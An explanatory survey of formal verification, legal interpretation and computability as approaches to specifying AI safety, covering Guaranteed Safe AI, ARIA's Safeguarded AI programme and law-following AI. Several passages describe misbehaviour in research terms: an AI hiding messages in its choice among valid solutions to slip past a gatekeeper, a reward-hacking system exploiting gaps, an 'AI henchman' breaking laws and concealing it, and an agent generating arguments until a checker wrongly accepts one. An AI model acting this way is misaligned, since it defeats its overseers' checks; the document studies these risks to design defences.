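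Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with specifications that are easy to write. They put aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and point to laws that are already precise, such as the one requiring valid credentials to log in. Much of the infrastructure they want to protect has fallen far short of this standard. They write that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. However, a formal law that only someone with the code can launch a missile would have been true even though the code was so easy to guess.

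### Proving a whole stack at once

Relying on the login law still takes a lot of trust, because a mistake in the program, the compiler that translates it, or the processor that runs it can break the law. Adam Chlipala, the engineer who writes the newsletter Structure and Guarantees, argues that engineers can reduce this problem by verifying more of the system. His *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* describes a lightbulb controlled over the internet. A single proof covers all its digital parts, from the program through the compiler to the processor, which runs on a reconfigurable chip.

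Let A be the law for the bulb, perhaps that the light changes only after a valid command. The program P is written in a language with a formal definition L, and the compiler translates it into machine code C(P), whose meaning comes from another definition, M. The proof has three parts:

- Everything that L allows P to do satisfies A.
- Everything that M allows C(P) to do is something that L allows P to do.
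- Everything the processor does when it runs C(P) is something that M allows.

It follows that everything the processor does when it runs C(P) satisfies A. This conclusion doesn't mention the middle specifications, L and M, so they are no longer in the trusted base, though each can be as long as a book. A sceptical reader needs to check only A, which might fit on a page, and the description of how the hardware behaves.

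This works only if the parts of the proof are consistent with each other. Suppose the proof about P assumes that reading item 101 of a list of 100 gives a harmless default value. The proof about the compiler might treat the same read as an error after which anything may happen, which is the actual rule in C. Each proof is valid on its own, yet the compiler may delete a safety check that the program relies on. If engineers join the proofs in one system, both must use the same L, so one of them will fail. Mistakes in L can then remain only if they don't affect A.

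Chlipala's follow-up project was a garage-door opener, demonstrated on a Lego garage. A cryptographic protocol ensures that only the holder of a private key can open or close the door over the internet. This time the proof covers only the software, so people again have to trust the description of the microcontroller's behaviour. A door that never opens would satisfy the top law, as would one that closes on a child after the owner presses the button, and verifying the lower layers would not reveal these omissions.

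Chlipala hopes to keep models of people out of the top-level laws for the same reason. He considers humans the worst kind of thing to put in a specification, a complicated legacy system whose values never had to be readable by a computer. An AI system could still build detailed models of people, and its designers could prove that the models help it achieve some simpler goal. He also worries about the common alternative of telling an AI system to learn what people want and then do it. While it is still learning, nothing stops it from provoking people through their social-media feeds to get information from their reactions.

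The analogy with compilers is imperfect. A mistake in L that doesn't affect A is harmless, because A contains everything the user wanted from the bulb. But if the top law of an AI system never mentions people, a badly wrong model of them might not affect the proof, even though it would matter a great deal to them. Chlipala admits that we may not be clever enough to find a top law that avoids this problem.

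### Objections to the world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, reviewed the reasons people give for relying on proofs. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do for AI. He first observes that even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than any verification tool can handle. The advocates mostly agree, but their proofs are about what the AI system proposes, so the system itself can remain a black box.

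His central complaint is that Guaranteed Safe AI only shifts the problem to the world model, which somebody still has to show matches the real world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) develops the same objection at length. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that bugs in the program wouldn't cause certain failures, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing, and about half of all Mars missions have failed.

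Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A model that gives the temperature of a machine as "below 50 degrees" can be correct even if it can't predict the actual temperature, and for many laws that is enough. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen and probably some things that can't. It also doesn't need complete measurements of the starting conditions, which Dickson doesn't expect anyone to have for a human body or brain in the near term. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro makes the related point that people can prove that a frictionless pendulum-like system conserves energy, and so establish limits on its motion for all time, without simulating it.

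Such a model is hard to make narrow enough to be useful. "The temperature is below a million degrees" is also sound, but no power station could use it to prove its schedules safe. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. He had attended the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper was drafted and declined to become a co-author. So far, the evidence depends heavily on the domain. Engineers have good models of aircraft controllers and power lines, but when another commenter asked for a model of human psychology, nobody in the exchange produced one.

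Even a good model of a machine may not match the real machine. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the rowhammer attack. A proof might establish that a program can't change a certain memory cell, but an attacker can still alter that cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. Dalrymple and colleagues know about such attacks and suggest extending proofs down to the physics of the hardware. This can rule out rowhammer, but only because somebody has discovered the attack and included it in the model.

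Proponents of this view rely on monitoring to catch surprises nobody has discovered. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor tests the model. But a monitor can only detect what it measures, and some disasters are over before a backup can take control.

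Ammann's most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in hers they are at least written down. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system that can carry out a complicated dangerous plan must be able to predict the world fairly well, so adequate models must be possible. But people can't audit a model in a system's weights, and a proof has to cover every path, while a plan needs only one that works.

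One of Hatfield-Dodds's objections is about competition rather than models. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at many tasks. If people restrict AI to answering questions, he argues, somebody will turn it into an agent by asking it for the best next action in a loop. Omohundro answers that this is why physical machines should require proofs, whatever is sending the commands. His answer works only if nearly all of these machines check for proofs, because an unrestricted agent can use the ones that don't.

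### The DNA synthesiser

Much of this dispute has been about DNA synthesisers, which print DNA sequences to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted these machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said this was asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson reasoned that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole human body for simulated years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated than the simulated one.

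Omohundro later said that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would prove only that it prints nothing else. This proposal is reasonable, but their paper doesn't mention a list. It says that design software would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", which at least suggests the reading the critics responded to.

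Ammann proposes a law between these two. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect someone, so one could check whether any pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. The model would then need to include only a tiny patch of cell membrane. She concedes that this is too hard now, and that the law would also block some helpful gene therapies.

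| Law for the machine | What the world model must cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never print a listed pathogen | The machine, and how to compare sequences | New or altered pathogens |
| Print only approved sequences | The machine, and how to compare sequences | Every new sequence has to wait for approval |
| Print nothing that helps a virus to enter a human cell | Proteins on the surface of cells | Blocks some medicines, and allows poisons and crop diseases |
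| Print nothing that could harm people | The human body, and what customers do with the DNA | Nobody has such a model |

Each law in the table is closer to what people actually want than the one above it, but needs a model that is harder to build. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about the last law, but their argument hardly applies to the first two, whose proofs need no biology. The approved list does need biology, but the board supplies it in advance, using ordinary scientific judgement. A proof can then establish that the machine follows the board's decisions, but not that the decisions were good.

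### Objections to the specification

Even a perfect world model wouldn't help prevent a harm that the laws don't mention. For example, a sequence for a deadly crop disease could satisfy Ammann's law about human cells. The risk is greater when an AI system is searching hard for a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an easily measured substitute for harm may agree with people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the substitute. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate, which would reduce the effort saved by leaving the laws incomplete.

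Requiring that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely is meant to limit the pressure on it to exploit gaps. If a law requires a drone to stay at least five metres from everyone, the drone gains nothing under that law by moving from five metres to fifty, whereas a reward for distance would keep pushing it further away. This is an advantage of laws over scores, but the system will usually have some other goal, such as fast deliveries, and that goal can still push it towards unsafe behaviour that the laws don't rule out.

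Omohundro and another commenter debated this under Dickson's post, using bridges as an example. Omohundro pointed out that engineers have precise rules for safe bridges, and that an AI designer could prove its bridge follows them. The commenter replied that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and look for places where the rules don't guarantee strength. Omohundro agreed that current rules probably wouldn't stop a powerful adversary. He proposed defining a class of possible attacks and proving that none of them works, but somebody then has to decide which attacks belong in the class.

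Even a narrow safety property can be hard to define. Hatfield-Dodds offered a bet on whether anyone could pick a formally verified lock. Readers asked what "pick" meant, and whether it would count if a robot arm took the master key from his pocket and put it in the lock. One reader thought that finding a good definition was a large part of the difficulty.

Ammann answers that AI tools can search a draft specification for surprising consequences and show them to the people writing it. Regulators and the public can also inspect a written specification, and may notice what the writers missed. Ammann adds that other approaches to AI safety also face the difference between what people write and what they mean. These are good reasons to prefer a written law to an unwritten one, but they don't show that the list will be long enough.

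She also describes a design that avoids some of the work. An advanced AI controller runs a machine, and a simple, trusted controller stands by. The verifier has to show only that for the next couple of steps the machine will stay in a condition from which the simple controller could recover, rather than that the advanced controller is safe forever. If it can't show this, the simple controller takes over. This shortens the proof considerably and places no other limits on how the advanced controller behaves. The designers still have to define the safe states to which the simple controller returns the machine, and the design doesn't account for any harm that definition omits.

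Another of Ammann's answers can bring back the need for a complete specification. A hostile AI system might hide a message or a side effect in its choice among acceptable solutions. If the specification allowed 1,024 schedules for the power stations, the choice could convey about ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the system can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. But a specification with a unique answer has to settle every detail of the schedule, including those the company hoped to leave out. She would also accept an upper limit on the number of bits, which is more practical and lets the company leave a few choices open.

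The most common answer to both kinds of objection is to build systems that are easy to verify. Engineers can divide a system into parts with clear boundaries, choose surroundings they understand, and reject any proposal that comes without a proof, instead of having to decide whether an arbitrary AI system is safe. When someone asked Omohundro whether a very complicated AI system would be verifiable, he said that the infrastructure should refuse its requests until it proved that they obeyed the rules. This works well for systems that are too complicated to analyse, although it also rejects some safe proposals. It helps less with the specification, because anything missing from a law will also be missing from a system designed around it.

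Ammann recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and similar domains with solid science behind them, but doesn't think it promising for safe chatbots because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating. In his view, advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI when arguing that they are important.

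### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of the approach is a British programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, backs it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", which checks each output against a specification before letting it through.

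The plan has since changed a lot. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a team that was to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had hoped that developers might not openly release the most dangerous kinds of AI, but now considered that hope disproved.

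Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is instead funding open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and the use of those tools on critical software. An earlier American programme gives some reason for optimism, because its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries people.

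The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles and must state the attacks and assumptions that their proofs cover. A separate team attacks each finished system. This is a fairer test than a proof alone, because the attackers can look for harms missing from the specification or weaknesses missing from the model.

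ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, not the critics' arguments, so the change is not evidence that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But the programme, which ends in late 2027, will now produce less evidence that they are possible. Some physical projects continue, including one on drug supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it could prevent the theft of powerful models.

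Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will rest mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people write these and look for edge cases. Another part is about how the people affected should decide which risks a specification may accept.

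## The view that laws should be interpreted, not completed

Lawyers have worked with incomplete specifications for far longer than programmers have. A statute can forbid fraud or require reasonable care without listing every act that counts, and judges decide the doubtful cases as they arise. Some legal scholars and AI researchers think AI developers should copy this method. They would give a system laws in ordinary words, have it interpret them sensibly, and let courts or other outside authorities settle disputes. The proposal depends on machines being able to fill gaps reliably with common sense, as buyers and sellers do with contracts.

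### Vehicles in the park

The standard example is a rule against taking vehicles into a public park, which the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in a 1957 lecture at Harvard. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart was mainly answering the legal realists, who in his view thought law more uncertain than it is because they studied hard appeal cases. Most applications of a rule are so obvious that nobody goes to court over them.

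Hart later called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". The idea came from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that language necessarily has it. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. Hart gave a reason to think so in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. He thought legislators would face the problem even with better words, because they have two handicaps.

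One handicap is ignorance of fact. If the world had a finite number of features and people knew every way they could combine, legislators could decide every case in advance. The assistant with 20 yes-or-no features is in such a world, and the table still has more than a million entries. The other is that legislators' aims are partly undecided. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace in the park mattered more than the convenience of drivers. They hadn't decided whether it also mattered more than the pleasure of a child with an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one. When the toy appears, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the aim of the rule more definite.

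In arguing that specifications are hard to write, Gonzalez treats Intended, the set of behaviours people want, as definite but laborious to describe. If Hart is right, the problem is deeper than length, because Intended has no boundary near the toy car until somebody decides where to put it. Anyone writing a complete specification would have to make that decision early, with less information.

People could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That would settle the case of the toy car, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs. Hart objects that such definitions settle future cases "in the dark".

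But he didn't think every law should be left open. A rule against killing works well because very few other facts outweigh the killing, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. "Reasonable care" is harder to reduce to a rule. Stopping, looking and listening before crossing a road is usually sensible, but perhaps not when a driver is rushing to hospital with a passenger who is bleeding to death. For safety at work, a legislature can set a general standard and let an agency write detailed rules for each industry. For AI, this suggests fixed prohibitions for acts that are wrong in almost any circumstances and interpretation for most of the rest.

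### Two men in a railway station

Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that words alone don't settle even the easy cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined patriots wanting to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, but it is far from clear that the rule should exclude it. Fuller argued that the case of an ordinary car is easy because people already have a good idea of the rule's purpose. Whether the aim is quiet or pedestrian safety, a noisy car has to stay out.

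Fuller's second example is a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Read literally, the law punishes the passenger and lets the other man go. Fuller asked whether a judge who did the opposite would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly thought not.

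The station law is too strong, because it forbids behaviour its drafters would accept, and too weak, because it allows behaviour they wanted to stop. A judge who considers the law's purpose can correct both faults without rewriting it. A theorem prover given the law's text and a medical definition of sleep would reproduce them.

Hart and Fuller disagreed about what a judge does in a doubtful case. Hart thought the judge exercises discretion, much as a legislator would. Fuller thought the judge looks for the purpose a reasonable person would see in the rule. Schauer notes that Fuller's approach should constrain the decision more, at least in theory. The difference matters if the interpreter is an AI system, because on Hart's account the system would sometimes be making law.

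### Who should fill the gaps

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, treat gap-filling as a power that a society has to give someone. They call a law complete if everyone it addresses agrees on its meaning and a court that knows the facts can apply it literally. Their definition concerns ambiguity, so a complete law can still be a bad one. They think no general law can be complete, because it has to cover many people and unforeseen cases for a long time.

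A law written for a single case can come closer to being complete. American states used to create companies one at a time by special bill, and each bill could deal with its company in detail. The number of bills and allegations of corruption grew, and in 1897 Delaware amended its constitution to require companies to incorporate under the general law.

Laws can be incomplete in two ways. Some describe a bad outcome broadly and leave open which acts cause it, as the law of negligence does. Others describe particular acts and miss similar ones, as German theft law did in the late nineteenth century when some people connected their homes to electricity lines without paying. The German Supreme Court acquitted them because the law defined theft as taking a thing, and the judges didn't consider electricity a thing. They refused to extend the law by analogy, since that would have punished people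 for something that wasn't a crime when they did it. The legislature added a new offence in 1900. English and American courts asked instead whether electricity was something that one person could take from another.

The German judges had a good reason to read the law narrowly, since a defendant can fairly object to going to prison under a rule that nobody had announced. But this reason applies mostly to people. Telling an AI system to refuse a doubtful request doesn't punish it, so developers could have it read prohibitions more broadly than a criminal court would.

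Pistor and Xu compare three bodies that could fill the gaps.

| Who fills them | When they act | Where this works best |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Before future cases, after a slow process | Acts that a law can describe in standard terms, when making rules afterwards would be unfair |
| Courts | When someone brings a case, usually after the harm | Acts too varied to describe in advance, in fields that don't change too fast for case law |
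| Regulators | Continuously, on their own initiative | Fast-changing fields where acts fit standard descriptions and can harm many outsiders |

Their main example is financial markets. English courts held people liable for some false statements to investors but hesitated to extend liability to simple carelessness. Parliament extended it to careless company directors in 1890, but new ways of cheating investors still appeared faster than courts or legislators could respond. AI seems closer to finance than to theft in this respect. If so, leaving the gaps to courts would be a mistake wherever an AI system could do a lot of damage before the first case was heard.

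### A contract for peas

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies a parallel theory from economics to AI. An ideal contract would state what an employee or supplier receives for every action in every possible state of the world. A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, is supposed to be equally complete, but in practice neither covers everything.

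They give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Contracts have such gaps for several reasons, most of which have a counterpart in AI:

- The parties can't think of everything, and neither can the designers of a reward function.
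- Thinking about and drafting more terms costs money, as does engineering a better reward.
- A court can't verify some facts, so the contract leaves them out. Similarly, engineers have no known way to train a system on some goals.
- The parties expect to learn more and renegotiate, just as developers expect to revise a reward.

Unlike the others, the last reason makes the incomplete contract the better choice. If important information will arrive next year, the parties may be better off leaving a question open, or having a court decide it then. A developer who does the same with an AI system has to consider what the system could do in the meantime.

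Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. They point out that incomplete contracts still work because law and custom supply implied terms. For example, a gardener who agrees to clear a path knows without being told not to throw the branches over the neighbour's fence. They propose research to build AI systems that connect an instruction with these outside rules as people do.

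They also write that employees have interests of their own, whereas an AI system in principle starts with the goal its designer gave it. But a system trained on an imperfect reward may score well on that reward at the designer's expense. Such a system benefits from some of the gaps, so the designer can't simply trust it to fill them.

### The price of deciding later

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of deciding cases in advance and deciding them as they arise. A rule, such as a speed limit of 10 km/h, gives the law its content before people act, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves much of the content to whoever applies it later. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for courts judging what they did. Kaplow stresses that how detailed a law is and when it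 gets its content are separate questions.

Here is an invented example. A city wants delivery robots to travel safely on its pavements. A detailed rule, with limits for every kind of pavement, crowd and weather, costs $100,000 to write and $10 to apply to each case. A standard requiring "a safe speed in the circumstances" costs $5,000 to write, but an expert has to think about each case, which costs $200. For n cases, the total costs are:

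- Rule: 100,000 + 10n
- Standard: 5,000 + 200n

The rule costs $95,000 more to write than the standard but saves $190 per case, so it is cheaper overall if it is applied to more than 500 cases ($95,000 ÷ $190).

If a language model can apply the standard for $10 per case, the standard costs $5,000 + $10n for n cases, which is $95,000 less than the rule however many cases there are.

| Cases | Rule | Standard applied by experts | Standard applied by a model |
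|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $101,000 | $25,000 | $6,000 |
| 500 | $105,000 | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | $150,000 | $1,005,000 | $55,000 |

The economic case for interpretation is that long rules were worth writing largely because human judgement was expensive, and a model provides something like that judgement cheaply.

The result depends on the assumptions. If ordinary software could apply the rule for one cent per case, the rule would become cheaper again after about 9,500 cases, which a large fleet of robots might reach in a day. If the model also got one more case in a hundred wrong than the rule did, and each mistake cost $10,000, the standard would cost an average of $100 more per case and the break-even point would fall to about 860 cases. But the rule will also give wrong results whenever something happens that its authors didn't foresee.

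Kaplow also argues in favour of rules that when people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. Cheap models help here too, because an agent could ask one what the standard requires before acting, though the answer would be a prediction of the eventual decision and might be wrong.

### Models that read the statute book

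*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for putting this into practice. It proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert, and that it require developers to design these agents to obey the law. An agent would still serve its user loyally, but only within the law.

They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but breaks the law whenever this helps its user and it expects to get away with it. The difference matters most in government. A ruler who wants something illegal done currently needs many officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI henchmen could remove that obstacle. Suing afterwards is often a weak protection, because immunity rules shield officials and the state.

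Earlier legal writing about such machines mostly assumed that computers couldn't interpret laws in ordinary words, so programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this assumption outdated because language models can already read and reason about laws with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the laws that apply, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Translating a law into code also requires choosing one exact meaning for words like "reasonable", which is the freezing of meaning that Hart warned about, and someone has to update the code whenever the law changes.

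The proposal mainly concerns central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). It doesn't require agents to obey every law perfectly, and it suggests that an agent should perhaps sometimes take an action that may be illegal. The agents would have duties but wouldn't need rights.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, 2026) places this proposal in a wider field and describes three uses of law. An AI system can obey laws. It can also use lawyers' methods to interpret other instructions, including the written principles that AI companies give their models. And designers can borrow legal institutions, such as the rules on when an employee must ask the employer for clarification or may delegate a task.

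Courts interpret laws partly through precedent, which means that earlier decisions guide later ones. A ruling that admits one child's toy car to the park supports admitting the next child's. Courts also use canons, which are general guides to reading legal texts. According to one canon, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those listed, so "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably doesn't include a pram. Kolt and colleagues argue that companies' principles have fewer worked examples than legal rules do. A principle such as "uphold fairness" comes with a handful of scenarios, whereas courts have tested legal rules on real disputes, often for centuries.

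Canons reduce doubt, but Hart pointed out that they are also general rules that need interpretation. Lawyers also disagree about method. A textualist gives most weight to a law's words and a purposivist to its aim, so they might well decide the cases of Fuller's two men in opposite ways. Designers would therefore have to choose a method of interpretation, as well as which country's laws apply and which areas of law matter. Writing down these choices would take much less text than a complete specification, but a mistake in one of them could affect every case.

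### Laws written for people

Existing laws rely on unstated assumptions about the people who obey them. In many countries, for example, public bodies have to answer citizens' requests for records. This is manageable because writing a request takes time that most people would rather spend on other things. An AI agent could send a million requests in a day without breaking that law, and officials would never get to the genuine ones.

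Laws also leave much to ordinary human motives. In much of the English-speaking world, a passer-by has no general legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger. Legislators can accept this gap because most people would try to help anyway. A machine that only followed the law could stand by and watch, just as the idle program satisfies every pure prohibition. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that legal alignment is a "lower bound" rather than a full solution.

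Many crimes also require a particular state of mind. Someone who makes a false statement commits fraud only if he knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true. Kolt and colleagues doubt that concepts such as intent always suit AI systems. If nobody can say what a system intended, a rule about intent may fail to cover it even when it causes the same harm a person would. One of their suggestions is that developers hold the system to the rules that would apply if it were human, even where the law doesn't cover machines. This would extend human duties to AI systems, but someone would still have to decide what counts as knowledge or intention in a machine.

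New technology makes all of this worse, because legislators usually respond after it has spread. Kolt and colleagues reply that law at least has established ways to change, and that agents that read current law would pick up amendments without anyone rewriting their code. They also suggest that human laws could slow agents enough for people to supervise them. That might happen where a law requires notice or a signature, but the law on public records contains nothing that would slow an agent.

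### Convenient readings

The flexibility that would free Fuller's passenger can also excuse an agent that wants to break the law. Suppose an agent manages flats for a landlord, and the law requires "reasonable notice" before a visit. The agent could write a hundred different arguments that ten minutes is reasonable. If a second model checked them and had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each bad argument, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A better checker would lower that chance, but the agent could raise it again by writing more arguments. Even a fairly honest agent could end up relying on a bad argument if it kept looking until it found one that worked.

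Courts have defences against clever arguments. The tenant's lawyer argues the other side, a judge with no stake in the result decides, and the judge usually has to give reasons that a higher court can review. An agent that settles the question alone has none of these defences. Developers could add a second model to argue for the tenant, or require the agent to ask a person when the law is unclear. Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems give legally valid justifications for their decisions, though they note that current methods for identifying a model's real reasons are often unreliable.

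If developers told the agent to refuse any action that might be illegal, it would do very little, because almost anything might be illegal on some reading. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have a strong motivation to obey the law, which is the most direct answer to this problem. That motivation matters because a henchman and a law-following agent could produce identical legal advice and then act differently on it. The proposal therefore requires developers to train the motivation into the agent reliably, which legal drafting cannot do.

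### Why not learn what people want?

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with O'Keefe in 2020. He argued that nobody can write a program that states exactly what breaks the law, so developers would have to train an AI system to learn it. Shah asked why they wouldn't instead train it to learn what people want, since this shouldn't be harder and would produce a much more useful system.

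O'Keefe answered that law is more definite than human values. It has official texts, many decisions that apply them, and courts to settle disagreements. A system that learned a lawyer's general skills could apply them to many laws, so obeying all those laws might not be much harder than obeying one.

Shah replied that this changes the original attraction of law, which was that people could write it down explicitly. A system that has to understand the law from thousands of texts and examples is relying on its intelligence, and an intelligent system should understand ordinary requests too. Everyday life also has far more examples of what people want than of what is legal. Shah found it easier to tell when he was acting against the wishes of someone he knew than when he was acting illegally. But he agreed that learning law sounded better than learning a single true set of human values and then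 optimising for it forever.

Neither side clearly won, because they were partly answering different questions.

Shah's objection is strong against the claim that law is easier to learn, since language models can now read both statutes and ordinary requests, and either task takes a lot of common sense. But an AI henchman that understands its user perfectly well may still help the user cheat a tenant, whom the law is partly there to protect. Shah answered that the state could hold the user responsible, with AI systems helping the police. O'Keefe worried that a loyal agent would then have a reason to hide what it had done, and that users would learn not to ask.

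The better argument for law is that people disagree about what is right, and a company that trains an AI system on its own view of human values is deciding for everyone else. Kolt and colleagues argue that laws in a democracy have more legitimacy, because legislators make them in public and voters can replace the legislators. This supports obeying the law only where the lawmaking process deserves trust. Hart and Fuller were writing soon after the Nazis had committed crimes in the name of law, and it would be terrible to build an agent that perfectly obeyed the laws of such a state. Somebody therefore has to decide which legal systems qualify, and the law of any one country can't settle that.

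Precision is a more limited advantage. "Theft" is narrower than "harm", and courts have probably already considered most common disputes about it. The advantage shrinks in borderline cases, such as whether electricity can be stolen.

Courts also let people settle disagreements without first agreeing on values. If the landlord's agent gives a tenant ten minutes' notice, a judge can decide that this wasn't reasonable, order compensation and set a precedent for other agents. This method depends on correcting mistakes after they happen. It would be of little use after an agent had helped someone start an epidemic, so a prohibition on that has to work the first time.

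## The view that no finite set of checkable rules can settle every case

Some laws have to work the first time, so somebody has to check a program against them before it runs. Some computer scientists argue that no finite set of rules can make that check for every program, even if everyone agrees on what the law means. They rely on theorems about what computers can calculate, the oldest from 1936. Most of these theorems are about checking whether a program obeys a law, rather than writing the law.

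### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show that. But if it is still running after a year, it might stop later or run forever.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program obeys a law. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, looking for an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden act, called "opening the safe". Otherwise it keeps looking forever. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have checked every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, but nobody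 has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program obeys the law "never open the safe".

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result to everything else that programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it behaves that way. To see why, suppose a tool could determine, for every program, whether it ever opens the safe. To find out whether some other program stops, someone could block its access to the safe, add a final instruction that opens the safe, and run the tool on the combined program. The combined program opens the safe exactly when the original program stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

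Rice's theorem doesn't apply to facts about how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a machine can check by counting.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI that far surpasses the best human minds. They assumed that such a system could run any program and that people had already written a perfectly reliable set of rules for preventing harm. Even with such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program and every state of the world whether running the program will harm humans.

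These theorems still allow checkers that sometimes answer "I don't know". Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, explains that every such checker fails on infinitely many cases, but that there is no case every checker fails on, because a checker that fails on a case can be modified to store the right answer to it.

Somebody has to find that answer, and sometimes they do. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has an equivalent form that a program can test one number at a time. Suppose the program opens the safe if it finds a counterexample. Until November 2026, nobody could have certified that program as safe. Then a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).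 The program is now provably safe because there is no counterexample for it to find.

### Which laws evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads each program before deciding whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, although the search for one may never end. For example, a certificate that a program opens the safe could be the number of the step at which it does so.

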